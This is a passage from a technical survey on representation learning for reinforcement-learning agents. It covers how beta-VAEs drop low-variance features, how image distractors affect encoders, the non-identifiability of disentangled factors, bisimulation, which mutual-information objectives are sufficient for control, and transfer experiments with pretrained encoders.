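Engineers call this reverse water-filling. A single water level applies to all directions, as *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024) describes. Directions with more variance than the level receive bits and have an error equal to the level, and the others receive no bits. In a beta-VAE the level is $\beta s^2$. Raising it removes one direction after another until only the one with the greatest variance remains. Each value of $\beta$ therefore gives one point on the curve of the best possible trade-offs between information and error, as *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs* (2023) explains.

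So far this is only a bound on what any code could achieve. Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, solved the linear beta-VAE's loss and found the same threshold. For a direction above the threshold, the best latent has noise variance $\sigma^2 = \beta s^2/v$, and its mean $\mu$ varies across images with variance $1 - \beta s^2/v$. These two variances add up to 1, so averaging the KL formula for one latent, $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - \ln\sigma^2 - 1)$, over images leaves only $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\sigma^2$. This equals $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(v/\beta s^2)$, as the bound requires. When $v$ falls to $\beta s^2$, the mean stops varying, the noise variance reaches 1, and the latent becomes pure noise, which is usually called posterior collapse.

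In Wang and Ziyin's solution, having too few latents removes the weakest directions and leaves the others intact. Too high a threshold removes weak directions and also shrinks those that survive, because the decoder reconstructs only a fraction $1 - \beta s^2/v$ of each one on average.

Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO!*, had earlier found the threshold for $\beta = 1$. They proved that the best linear solution under the ELBO, the ordinary VAE's training objective, has one scaled principal component in each column of the decoder. This fixes the rotation, which plain reconstruction leaves open. They also showed that the KL term adds no bad local optima in the linear case, although most earlier work had assumed that this term causes the collapse. A model trained on the exact likelihood, without the VAE approximation, leaves out the same weak directions when $s^2$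 is too large, because its pixel-noise term can account for them.

The threshold depends only on the product of $\beta$ and $s^2$, and reward does not appear in it at all.

### A wall and a lamp

In an example room, a wall covers 4,000 pixels that brighten and dim together with a standard deviation of 0.05. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a person would hardly notice the change. A separate lamp covers 4 pixels and spends half the time 0.5 above its average brightness and half the time 0.5 below it. The lamp alone determines which action is right. The right action earns +1 and the wrong action earns −1.

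The wall's direction has variance $4{,}000 \times 0.05^2 = 10$, and the lamp's has variance $4 \times 0.5^2 = 1$. A plain linear autoencoder with one latent would keep the wall and lose the lamp. A beta-VAE with two latents has room for both, so the outcome depends on the threshold. Take $s^2 = 0.05$:

| Setting | Threshold | Wall | Lamp | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.05 | 3.82 bits | 2.16 bits | 1 |
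| $\beta = 40$ | 2 | 1.16 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| $\beta = 40$, lamp errors weighted tenfold | 2 for the wall, 0.2 for the lamp | 1.16 bits | 1.16 bits | 1 |

The rewards are for the best possible policy, acting on the encoder's mean output without the added noise. At $\beta = 40$ the code contains no information about the lamp, so every policy is right half the time and the mean reward is 0. The reconstructions would still look good, because they would show the wall's changes at 80% of their true size and the lamp always at its average brightness.

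The 2.16 bits in the first row are the KL term, which can exceed the information the latent receives. A lamp with two settings can supply at most 1 bit. The rest arises because the latent's values cluster around two points instead of following the Gaussian prior. The linear solution is the same whether the values cluster or follow a Gaussian, because its loss depends only on variances.

At $\beta = 40$, the autoencoder would keep a lamp of this brightness only if it covered more than 8 pixels. It would keep the wall if the wall covered more than 800 pixels, even though each wall pixel varies 100 times less than a lamp pixel.

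This happens only if the wall's pixels change together. If each pixel changed independently, with the same standard deviation of 0.05, every direction in the wall would have variance 0.0025, and the VAE would leave out the whole wall even at $\beta = 1$. The total variance would still be 10, but it would be spread over 4,000 directions. A linear VAE is therefore better at ignoring fine camera grain than shadows, changes in lighting and large moving backgrounds, which alter many pixels together.

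Multiplying the lamp's squared errors by 10 changes the first term of its loss to $10d/(2s^2)$. The best error becomes $\beta s^2/10 = 0.2$, which is below the lamp's variance of 1, so the code stores the lamp again, with as many bits as the wall. The wall's number of bits does not change because the two directions share no pixels. If the policy received a noisy sample of the code instead of the mean, it would misread the lamp in about 2.3% of steps and average 0.95. Choosing this weighting requires knowing which pixels matter, and the image alone does not contain that information. Agents for real images need another source for it, such as the reward.

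### When distractors take every latent

Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko (2026), in *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?*, tested this kind of failure in a small simulated system whose hidden state they knew. The signal was four numbers that oscillated over time. The distractor was four other numbers, independent of the signal, each of which kept 90% of its value from one step to the next and added random noise. At every step, the encoder received 20 numbers, a fixed linear mixture of the signal, the distractor and a little observation noise. It compressed them to four latents, exactly enough for the signal. Potapov and colleagues then made the distractor stronger and used a linear probe to check how well the latents predicted the true signal.

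They compared a VAE with latent prediction, a decoder-free method also called JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture). Its encoder $f$ turns each observation into a code, and a predictor $g$ learns to make $g(f(x_t))$ match the code of the next observation, $f(x_{t+1})$. Training also needs a way to stop the encoder from giving every observation the same code. *Predictive Closure* (2026) points out that the loss does not specify which features of the observation the code should hold.

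As the distractor grew, the VAE's probe score fell to about zero, while latent prediction kept a high score. The comparison was uneven, because latent prediction used the order of the observations and the VAE did not. When Potapov and colleagues also trained the VAE to reconstruct the next observation, its score rose to between 10% and 20%. Both versions of the VAE still scored lower than four random mixtures of the 20 inputs. Random mixtures contain some of the signal by chance, so the lower scores mean that training had removed signal.

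With a weak distractor, PCA captured the signal in principal components 1 to 4. As the distractor's variance overtook the signal's, the signal moved to components 5 to 8. The first four components then scored about as badly as the VAE, while the next four scored better than latent prediction and were more stable under a strong distractor. The VAE failed because it had four latents for eight strong directions, and training for reconstruction assigns latents to the highest-variance directions first.

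Potapov and colleagues used this to design an autoencoder with more latents. All the latents contribute to the reconstruction, and a learned gate picks the four that a predictor can forecast best. They fixed the length of each latent's weight vector at 1 to stop the network from making prediction easy by shrinking its latents. The gated version matched or beat latent prediction across the noise levels, but had some trouble at zero distractor strength, where the distractor's latents were constant and so perfectly predictable.

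This result counts against the argument in *VJEPA* (2026), a paper on a probabilistic form of latent prediction, that a reconstruction loss forces a model to encode noise. The conclusion holds when the model has unlimited capacity and no penalty on the information it encodes. But because of its threshold, a linear VAE leaves out noise that is weak in every direction, and with enough latents it can encode strong noise without losing the signal. *VJEPA* also assumes that the encoder supplying the prediction targets has already removed the noise, which is what latent prediction has to learn to do.

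Predictability worked as a guide to the signal in Potapov and colleagues' system because they had defined the signal as the oscillating part. They acknowledge that the boundary is less clear in realistic problems. In the wall and lamp example, if the wall brightens and dims slowly while the lamp switches at random, a gate based on predictability would wrongly select the wall, because the wall is easy to predict and the lamp is impossible to predict. The test also had no actions or rewards, so it measured how well a code recovers a chosen state, not how well an agent acts on it.

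In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) worked out more generally when each approach drops irrelevant variation. Their joint-embedding methods match the codes of two altered copies of the same input, as some contrastive losses do. Their reconstruction methods redraw the original input from an altered copy. They solved linear versions of both exactly.

The wall and lamp give a simple case of their result. The model has one latent, and each image is altered by adding random brightness to the wall. The autoencoder must reconstruct the wall's original brightness from the altered copy, which becomes harder as the added variation grows. If the added variation has $\alpha$ times the wall's natural standard deviation, the wall's effective variance in reconstruction is $10/(1+\alpha^2)$. The lamp has variance 1, so the latent encodes the lamp only when $\alpha$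 exceeds 3. With joint embedding, any $\alpha$ above zero is enough, because the lamp is then the only part of the image that stays the same between copies.

Van Assel and colleagues find that, when the alterations also disturb the useful features, joint embedding needs more carefully chosen alterations than reconstruction if the irrelevant variation is weak, and less carefully chosen ones if it is strong. With either method, more data cannot replace suitable alterations, so whoever chooses them has to know roughly what is irrelevant. A model trained on labels, given enough examples, can learn to ignore the irrelevant variation.

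They also tested deep networks on photographs with added noise, blur or pixelation. From the mildest to the most severe damage, classification accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% for MAE, a masked autoencoder that redraws hidden parts of an image, compared with 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL, two joint-embedding methods. This agrees with the theory for strong noise, although the three networks differ in more than their loss functions.

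### What changes in deep networks

A nonlinear encoder can use codes that no matrix can produce. But a similar calculation shows that if the lamp has two equally likely settings, even the best possible code drops it once $\beta s^2$ reaches the lamp's variance of 1.

Wang and Ziyin tested their thresholds on small nonlinear networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With five latents and $s^2 = 1$, the linear theory predicted that the latents would collapse one by one at $\beta$ values of 2.57, 2.84, 3.25, 3.74 and 5.12. As $\beta$ passed these values, the generated digits lost variety and sharpness, and all the latents had collapsed by around $\beta = 5$. The predictions fit these results well, but digits on a plain black background are much simpler than most camera images.

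Rolínek and colleagues explain why a deep VAE might still resemble PCA. Around an image, a smooth decoder is nearly linear. The VAE adds independent noise to each latent, and the decoder turns that noise into errors in the picture. Training reduces this error by giving more precision, meaning less noise, to latents that affect the picture strongly and less precision to the others. This works best when the latents' effects on the picture are at right angles to one another. In one of their examples, rotating two well-aligned latents by 45° more than doubled the smallest achievable error for the same total precision. The latents of a deep VAE therefore tend to follow local principal components. On dSprites, the dataset of white shapes, runs whose latents were closer to this alignment also had higher disentanglement scores.

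The connection helps explain why beta-VAEs often separate factors, but it is indirect. The VAE separates the wall from the lamp because they affect the picture by different amounts, not because they are different objects.

In real photographs, the useful information can lie in the directions with the least variance. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* reports an experiment on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. A classifier reached 45% accuracy on images reduced to the high-variance directions that make up 90% of pixel variance, and 55% on images reduced to the low-variance directions that make up only 20%. For pictures without backgrounds, the high-variance directions were also useful for classification, so the background seems to be a large part of the problem. Deep autoencoders also learned the high-variance directions first,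 so stopping training early can lose a detail that the final network would have kept.

Changing the loss changes the order in which an autoencoder keeps directions. *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents* (Strano, Cerovaz and colleagues, 2026) writes the linear rule with a separate error weight for each direction, much like the tenfold weight on the lamp. In deep VAEs, Strano and colleagues replaced part of the pixel error with a comparison of features from other networks, similar to DARLA's feature loss. As the share of the feature loss grew, the latents held less information in total. When they adjusted $\beta$ to keep the total constant, the feature loss spread precision more evenly across the latents. If DARLA's loss worked in the same way, it could have brought back the hats by moving information towards them rather than by storing more. However, Strano and colleagues did not measure the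 effect on small objects, and they say that nobody can yet calculate the effective weights in a deep network.

### Moving objects

Unlike the lamp, most objects that matter to an agent move, and the linear rule overstates how readily an autoencoder drops them. A 4-pixel ball that is 1 unit brighter than its background and equally likely to appear in any of 1,000 separate places has a total variance of about 4, more than the lamp's. But a matrix cannot compute the ball's position. It treats each place as a separate pattern, so the variance spreads over 999 directions with 0.004 each. A linear VAE drops all of them even at $\beta = 1$, because each is below the threshold of 0.05.

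A nonlinear encoder can encode the position directly, as in Burgess and colleagues' beta-VAE, which represented a moving spot with two latents. Specifying one of 1,000 positions takes $\ln 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$ nats. This removes a squared error of about 4, which lowers the reconstruction loss by $4/(2 \times 0.05) = 40$ nats. Encoding the position therefore reduces the total loss as long as $\beta$ is below about $40/6.9 = 5.8$. The encoder keeps the position at $\beta = 1$, unlike in the linear case, and drops it at $\beta = 40$.

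Encoding the ball's position reduces the reconstruction error in proportion to the ball's area, while the information needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of places the ball can be. Doubling the area therefore doubles the highest $\beta$ at which the encoder still keeps the ball, while doubling the number of places lowers it by only about 9%. A deep encoder can thus retain moving objects that a linear one must lose, but small objects are still at a serious disadvantage.

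### Learned decoder noise

The wall-and-lamp example fixed $s^2$ at 0.05, but a VAE can learn $s^2$ during training. Lucas and colleagues show that in the linear case with $\beta = 1$, the best value is the average variance of the directions the latents leave out, so the threshold changes with how much of the image remains unexplained.

Learning $s^2$ would let the VAE keep the lamp. Suppose every pixel in the example has independent sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the VAE uses two latents at $\beta = 40$. Wang and Ziyin's formula for learned noise then gives $s^2 \approx 0.0009$, which lowers the threshold from 2 to about 0.04, far below the lamp's variance of 1. $\beta$ would have to exceed about 700 before the VAE dropped the lamp. Learning $s^2$ also means that $\beta$ and $s^2$ are no longer interchangeable, and *Beta-Sigma VAE* (2024) argues for treating them as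 separate settings.

But learned noise does not help when there are too few latents. With only one latent, the model still uses it to encode the wall. A busy background makes this worse in two ways, since its strong directions can use up the latents, and any that are left out raise $s^2$.

Lucas and colleagues recommend learning the noise to remedy collapse. Wang and Ziyin object that collapse can still happen unless $\beta$ is also small enough. The disagreement is minor for an ordinary linear VAE, where $\beta = 1$, because Wang and Ziyin's formula then predicts that every latent collapses only if all directions have the same variance. Their objection matters more at the high values of $\beta$ used for disentanglement.

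In deep networks, the result also depends on where training starts. Lucas and colleagues trained VAEs with 200 latents on MNIST. With $s^2$ fixed at 10, about 90% of the latents collapsed, compared with 27% at 1 and 3% at 0.1, broadly as the linear theory predicts. When the networks learned $s^2$, it ended up between 1.18 and 1.32 whatever its starting value. Yet 74% of the latents collapsed when it started at 10, and only 23% when it started at 0.01. The linear theory does not predict this gap, and Lucas and colleagues suggest that training gets stuck in local optima, where latents that collapsed early, while the assumed noise was still high, never recover.

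## Theory: whether factors can be recovered, and what a code needs for control

A VAE's latents tend to line up with the directions in which the images vary most, which may not be the generative factors. This raises the questions of whether any method could find the factors from unlabelled images, and whether an agent needs them to act well.

### Why images alone cannot identify the factors

Suppose a scene has two generative factors, an object's height $c_1$ and the brightness of the light $c_2$. They are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and spread 1, and a renderer turns each pair of values into an image. Now mix the factors by rotating them 45°:

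$$\tilde{c}_1 = \frac{c_1 + c_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \tilde{c}_2 = \frac{c_2 - c_1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The joint density of $c_1$ and $c_2$ depends only on $c_1^2 + c_2^2$, which a rotation leaves unchanged. The mixtures are therefore also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and spread 1. A second renderer could take the mixtures as its factors, undo the rotation and draw the same pictures with the same probabilities. An encoder whose latents follow height and brightness is disentangled if the first renderer made the images and entangled if the second one did. More images would not help to identify the renderer, because both produce the same distribution.

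Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the same problem arises for any two or more independent factors that have a probability density. Their proof replaces each factor with its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1, and transforms the percentiles into Gaussians. It then rotates the Gaussians and reverses the first two steps. The new factors have the same distribution as the original ones, but each new factor depends on every original factor. For example, if two uniform factors both start at 0.5 and the rotation is 45 degrees, raising only the second to 0.84 moves both new factors from 0.5 to 0.76. Infinitely many rotations work, each giving a different set of new factors.

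A beta-VAE does prefer some rotations to others, since its loss favours latents that follow local principal components. But it would learn the same code from the same images whichever of the two renderers had made them, and that code can be right for only one renderer. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success takes assumptions about both the method and the data. The method must prefer certain solutions, and the preferred solution must be the true one for the data. The theorem covers arbitrary data, but *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* notes that real scenes may have structure that favours the right answer.

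Locatello and colleagues tested this empirically by training more than 12,000 models, using six VAE-based methods on seven datasets, with 50 random seeds for each setting. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. For most of the methods, a stronger penalty made the noisy samples of the latents less correlated, but it generally made the encoder's means, which researchers usually pass on to the next stage, more correlated.

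The study found no reliable sign that classifiers learn from fewer examples when the code is more disentangled. The methods did not reliably produce disentangled codes, which weakens this result.

### Time, pairs and actions

The theorem applies to images in no particular order, but an agent sees images in sequence and knows which action it took between them. *Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* points out that this ordering violates the beta-VAE's assumption of independent samples but also offers a way around the theorem.

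*Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (Klindt, Schott and colleagues, 2020) measured how objects' positions and sizes change between neighbouring video frames, using more than 300,000 transitions from YouTube and driving footage. Most changes were small, with occasional large jumps. The paper models a change $\Delta$ in a factor with a probability density proportional to $\exp(-\lambda|\Delta|^{\alpha})$, where a smaller $\alpha$ means the factor mostly stays nearly still and sometimes jumps. It proves that if $\alpha$ is below 2, a model that exactly reproduces the distribution of image pairs must recover the true factors, up to their order and sign.

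To see why, suppose an object moves one unit to the right. In a code aligned with horizontal and vertical position, the latents change by 1 and 0, and $|\Delta|^\alpha$ summed over both is 1 for any $\alpha$. In a code rotated by 45°, both latents change by about 0.71. At $\alpha = 1$ the sum is then about 1.41, so the rotated code gives the same movement a lower probability. At $\alpha = 2$, the Gaussian case, the sum is $0.71^2 + 0.71^2 \approx 1$, so both codes give the movement the same probability.

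The proof also assumes that the factors change independently and that the model uses the correct $\alpha$ and $\lambda$. As Klindt and colleagues acknowledge, the first assumption fails in real videos, because an object's apparent size often changes as it moves.

Pairs of images can distinguish the true factors from a rotated code without a model of how things move. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, give the example of two nearby frames of a robot arm in which only some joint angles have changed. In a rotated code, turning one joint would alter several latents, so too few would stay the same. They proved that such pairs identify the factors even if nobody knows which factors changed. The proof requires knowing how many changed, and for every factor there must be some chance that it is the only one unchanged in both of two randomly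 chosen pairs. Their algorithm estimates the number of changed factors from the data, finds the latents that differ least between the two images, and gives both images the average value of each. In a study of more than 15,000 models on five datasets, the algorithm reliably produced disentangled codes, and choosing among the models required no labels.

Known actions provide another kind of comparison. *From Pixels to Factors* describes a desk lamp with one switch for power and another for colour. Both properties sometimes change by themselves, but comparing what follows a press of the power switch with what follows doing nothing isolates the power. The method learns the ratio

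$$\frac{T(x' \mid x, a)}{T(x' \mid x, a_0)},$$

where $T$ is the probability density of the next image $x'$ given the current image $x$, $a$ is an action and $a_0$ means doing nothing. Every factor that the action leaves alone contributes equally to the top and the bottom, so it cancels, and the ratio depends only on the factor that the action changes. Under some further conditions, the paper proves that this identifies each factor up to an invertible rescaling. One condition is that every factor responds to at least one action, so the guarantee says nothing about the lamp's weight or shape, which no switch controls.

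Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, prove more general results for worlds in which actions affect only a few things and objects seldom interact. When there is too little information to separate all the factors, their theory predicts which ones will stay entangled.

DARLA's beta-VAE used neither the order of the frames nor the agent's actions, so the theorem fully applies to it. Researchers picked a model by eye, which supplied the information that the images could not. Several later agents instead use time or actions during training.

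### Bisimulation: which differences matter

A rotated code contains the same information as the original, so the best policy on each achieves the same reward. The rotated code may still be harder to learn from, and DARLA's argument for transfer no longer applies to it. A code prevents good decisions when it merges situations that call for different actions.

Bisimulation is a strict way to say which situations a code may safely merge. It is a grouping of states in which any two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ in the same group satisfy, for every action $a$ and every group $G$,

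$$R(s_1, a) = R(s_2, a) \quad \text{and} \quad P(G \mid s_1, a) = P(G \mid s_2, a).$$

Here $P(G \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the next state falls in group $G$. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same definition to whole histories of observations and actions, because one camera image may not reveal the full state.

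As an example, imagine an agent that operates a barrier at a road junction. At each step it either sends a car through or holds it back. Its camera shows a traffic light, a sign that lights up when a pedestrian asks to cross, and a tree whose leaves blow to the left or to the right. The sign lights up only while the traffic light is green. The light and sign can therefore be in three conditions, which makes six states when combined with the two leaf positions. Three groups are enough:

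| Group | Reward for sending | Reward for holding | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, sign off | +1 | 0 | Green, sign off (90%) or green, sign on (10%) |
| Green, sign on | +1 | 0 | Red |
| Red | −1 | 0 | Green, sign off |

The leaves don't affect any row, so states that differ only in their leaves can share a group. The two green groups give the same rewards but must stay separate, because one always leads to red and the other never does.

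Keeping all six states apart would also satisfy the definition. The distractor disappears only in the coarsest bisimulation, the one with the fewest groups. Freed and colleagues therefore stress that a loss that only rewards keeping enough information does not remove distractors, since a code that keeps everything also keeps enough. Their own agent relies on a capacity limit to remove distractors from the code. Finding the coarsest grouping exactly is infeasible in complex environments, so agents trained with bisimulation losses only approximate it.

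An autoencoder's loss adds up the error over all pixels, so if a tree fills half the picture, the autoencoder will drop a traffic light from its code before it drops the leaves.

### Which training objectives keep enough

Even the coarsest bisimulation can keep more information than the optimal policy uses. At the junction, the optimal policy is to send cars on green and hold them on red, whatever the pedestrian sign shows. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) distinguish two standards for a code in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*. A code is $\pi^*$-sufficient if states with the same code have the same optimal policy. It is $Q^*$-sufficient if they also have the same $Q^*(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards.

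With a discount factor of 0.9, sending a car on green is worth 9.31 when the sign is off and 8.54 when it is on. A code that shows only the traffic light is therefore $\pi^*$-sufficient but not $Q^*$-sufficient. Q-learning, which estimates these values from experience, is guaranteed to reach the optimal policy if the code is $Q^*$-sufficient, but not if the code is only sufficient to express the optimal policy.

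Rakelly and colleagues then examined three popular ways to train an encoder. Each maximises a mutual information between codes $Z$ and actions $A$ at different times:

| Objective | Quantity maximised | Sufficient for every reward? | What the code may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | $I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t)$ | Yes | Noise that nothing predicts |
| State-only | $I(Z_{t+k}; Z_t)$ | No | Things that the next action alone decides |
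| Inverse | $I(A_t; Z_{t+k} \mid Z_t)$ | No | Things outside the agent's control |

They assumed ideal conditions, in which the data covers every state and the networks fit every distribution perfectly. An objective that fails under these conditions has no guarantee under realistic ones either.

The counterexample to the state-only objective is a world with four states and two actions. Two of the states lead to the same pair of successors, but the action that leads to the rewarded successor is different in each. If the data comes from random actions, both states have the same distribution over successors, so a code that merges them still maximises the objective. An agent using this code has to take the same action in both states, and it earned a return of 0.5 where the optimum was 1.0.

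The inverse objective scores a code by how well it reveals which action the agent took. In its counterexample, the code merges two states. The action can always be identified from the outcome in both, but different actions lead to the reward. The return was again 0.5 instead of 1.0. Requiring the code to also predict the current reward does not fix this, because the two states can give the same reward now and differ only in what follows. At the junction, the agent's choices do not affect the light, the sign or the leaves, so successive images reveal nothing about its actions, and even a code that holds no information would maximise the inverse objective.

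The forward objective works because a code that predicts the future as accurately as the full state does must also predict future rewards as accurately, whatever the reward function. The proof assumes that reward depends only on the state, and the result can fail when reward also depends on the action. Suppose a lamp is switched on or off at random at every step, and the right action depends only on whether it is on. The lamp's current setting doesn't help predict the next state, so a code can omit it and still satisfy the forward objective.

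Rakelly and colleagues did not analyze VAEs, but they conjecture that a VAE code would be sufficient if it allowed perfect reconstruction and might not be otherwise. The linear VAE that dropped the lamp at $\beta = 40$ fits this conjecture.

### The catcher games

To test whether these gaps matter for real networks, Rakelly and colleagues used a simple video game called *catcher*. The agent moves a paddle left or right to catch a piece of falling fruit, and it gets a positive reward for a catch and a negative one for a miss. They trained each encoder on 50,000 steps of random play, froze it, and then trained an agent on its codes.

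The agent has no control over the fruit and, as expected, the code learned with the inverse objective did not preserve the fruit's position. A decoder trained to read the position from the code made large errors, and the agent learned more slowly and ended with a lower return. Collecting the data with an optimal player instead of a random one did not solve the problem.

In a second version, *catcher-grip*, the paddle is a gripper that must be open to catch the fruit. A single action can open or close the gripper, so the current image doesn't help predict whether it will be open at the next step. With the state-only objective, predicting the gripper's state from the code was about as accurate as guessing. The best the agent could do was move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random. The forward objective produced useful codes in both games, and agents using them did at least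 as well as agents that learned from pixels and reward alone.

The next test added ten coloured circles to the background, redrawn at random at every step. Learning from pixels and reward alone now performed poorly, and the gap between the sufficient and insufficient objectives widened. The forward objective also worked in *catcher* when the circles bounced predictably around the screen. But Rakelly and colleagues warn that with a more complex background and limited capacity, it might encode the moving background instead of the fruit.

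They also tried training agents to copy nearly optimal $Q$-values directly. Agents with insufficient codes still played worse, although their average error was about the same as that of agents with sufficient codes. A small error in a few states can change which action ranks highest, so a low average prediction error is poor evidence that a code has kept what the agent needs.

### Noise that moves

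The circles that jump at random and the circles that bounce pose different problems. *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Saran and colleagues, 2024) formally distinguishes these two kinds of noise. Independent noise, such as the jumping circles or camera grain, is drawn afresh at every step. Exogenous noise, such as the bouncing circles or geese wandering through the background, evolves over time without any influence from the agent.

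They studied encoders trained on videos without recorded actions or rewards, and compared an autoencoder with forward modelling and temporal contrastive learning. Forward modelling predicts a later frame from the code. Temporal contrastive learning trains a classifier to tell whether one frame followed another or came from a different video.

When the only noise is independent, Misra and colleagues prove that forward modelling and temporal contrastive learning both recover the underlying states from a reasonable number of videos, without actions. The agent can then learn its task on the frozen code, and the number of episodes it needs does not grow with the complexity of the encoder. Among other conditions, the videos must cover every reachable state, whoever acted in them must have ignored the noise, and any two states must differ in what tends to follow them. In Rakelly and colleagues'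 counterexample, the state-only objective fails because it merges two states that have identical futures under random play. The last condition excludes this case, so the counterexample does not contradict the proof.

No comparable guarantee is known for autoencoders. An autoencoder can lower its loss by encoding independent noise, but a forward model cannot, because noise in the current frame does not help predict later frames.

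When distractors evolve over time, no method that learns from video alone has a general guarantee. Misra and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of many identical mazes, where the agent controls one and other agents move through the rest. Without a record of the actions, the video doesn't show which maze is the agent's, so a safe code has to represent all of them.

Their proof uses a simpler world with $d$ on-off switches, each of which flips between frames with the same probability. The agent controls only one switch, but the actions taken in the recordings happened to flip it as often as the others flipped by themselves. All $d$ versions of this world, one for each switch the agent might control, therefore produce the same videos. If an encoder has too few distinct codes, it must confuse the two settings of some switch, and in one of the versions that switch decides the reward. To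 guarantee a return within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, the encoder needs more than $2^{1/(4\varepsilon) - 1}$ codes. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ that is about 17 million codes, even though the task has only two relevant states. Neither more video nor more practice on the frozen code changes this. Recording the actions removes the difficulty, because only one switch responds to them.

This is a worst case. Misra and colleagues suggest that video may be enough when the agent's own state predicts the next frame better than anything else of similar size. For example, if dozens of people walk through the background, a small code can't represent them all and may predict the next frame better by representing the agent.

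### Pixel area again

Another example in the paper compares forward modelling with the contrastive method. The state and the distractor are each a single bit that flips at every step. Of $m$ noisy pixels, $l$ copy the distractor and the rest copy the state, each with 80% accuracy. Two more pixels show the two bits exactly. The encoder can store only one bit, so it cannot keep both the state and the distractor.

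The contrastive loss is the same for both choices, whatever $l$ is, because either bit distinguishes real pairs of frames from false ones equally well. In forward modelling, the loss above the best possible is $0.69 + 0.19\,l$ nats for the encoder that keeps the state and $0.69 + 0.19\,(m - l)$ for the one that keeps the distractor. Forward modelling therefore favours whichever bit controls more pixels. With ten pixels, of which three follow the distractor, the losses are 1.27 and 2.04, and the encoder keeps the state. With seven following the distractor, the losses are reversed and the encoder keeps the distractor. The same calculation applies to an autoencoder choosing between these two encoders. Predicting later frames removes independent noise, but as long as the model predicts pixels, it still favours large distractors over small but decisive details.

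Misra and colleagues tested the methods in a grid world, where the agent has to find a yellow key, and in two shooting games built on Doom. They overlaid the image with ten coloured diamonds that moved along fixed paths as distractors. They froze each encoder before training the agent.

Without the diamonds, forward modelling and the contrastive method both produced successful agents. The autoencoder did well in the Doom games but badly in the grid world, and the paper calls its performance "unpredictable". With the moving diamonds, the contrastive method failed completely. Images decoded from its codes showed the diamonds but left out important parts of the scene. Forward modelling still worked, though much less well in the grid world, and it got much worse with larger or more diamonds. When the diamonds in the grid world jumped to new random places at every frame, adding more made forward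 modelling only slightly worse. The results match the theory well, although each rests on only three random seeds.

ACRO performed best. It had access to the agent's actions and trained its encoder to predict them from pairs of observations. A diamond unaffected by the agent doesn't help predict those actions, so this training doesn't push the encoder to represent it. But ACRO's loss belongs to the same family as the inverse objective that failed to encode the fruit in *catcher*. ACRO is therefore a good choice when everything beyond the agent's control is irrelevant, but it is risky when some of it determines the reward.

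### One code for every task

Rakelly and colleagues analysed three objectives, and only the forward one is sufficient for every reward function. But its code must capture everything predictable, whether or not the current task depends on it. They conjecture that any general-purpose code must capture this much, but leave the question open.

A code that works for every task can be far larger than a code for one task. Suppose a scene has 20 independent yes-or-no features, each of which tends to persist from one step to the next. A task that depends on one feature needs a code with only two values, but a code for every task needs $2^{20}$, or about a million, because for each feature there is some task whose reward depends on it. At the junction, the leaves stop being a distractor if the agent is rewarded for photographing the tree when its leaves blow to the left.

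An encoder meant to serve many tasks, such as DARLA's, therefore has to use capacity on details that an individual task doesn't need. An encoder trained on one task's reward can drop the leaves and keep the traffic light, but it may need retraining when the task changes.

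## Transfer experiments since DARLA

DARLA transferred better than its entangled counterpart, but the counterpart's code also held more information. Testing whether disentanglement itself helps requires many encoders that are disentangled to different degrees, and a way to account for other properties that vary with disentanglement.

Transfer also depends on whether the change is a new combination of known values or a new value. Suppose a robot trains with red cubes on the left of a table and blue cubes on the right. A red cube on the right is a new combination, the case that DARLA's argument fits best. A green cube is a new value, so the colour latent may take a value that the policy has never received. If the encoder's training images had no green cubes either, it may also get the cube's position wrong.

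### 240 encoders and a robot finger

Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, ran a much larger test than DARLA's ("OOD" means out of distribution, or unlike the training data). A robot finger with three joints, in a bowl-shaped arena, had to reach a cube or, in a harder task, push it to a target position. The images had seven generative factors: the three joint angles, the cube's two position coordinates, its rotation and its colour. The researchers had labels for all seven, so they could measure how disentangled each code was. Dittadi (2022), in *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, notes that experimental studies of disentanglement had largely used toy datasets and rarely examined generalisation in later tasks thoroughly.

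Träuble and colleagues trained 240 VAEs with ten latents each on simulated images of cubes in eight colours. Half were beta-VAEs. The other half used the algorithm of Locatello, Poole and colleagues, which learns from pairs of images that differ in only some factors. They set $\beta$ to 1, 2 or 4, added noise to the training images for half of the encoders, and repeated every setting with ten random seeds. They chose these methods because earlier work had shown that they produce a wide range of codes, including fully disentangled ones.

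Then they froze the encoders and trained policies on the codes. They trained 20 policies on each encoder for reaching, and 10 policies on each of 96 encoders for pushing. They repeated the policy training with a penalty on the weights in the policy's first layer, for a total of 11,520 policies. Every policy also received the joint angles and velocities directly, so it needed the code only to locate the cube.

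During policy training the cube had one of four colours. The seven test settings were:

- the four training colours
- the other four colours, which the encoder had trained on but the policy had not
- colours new to both the encoder and the policy
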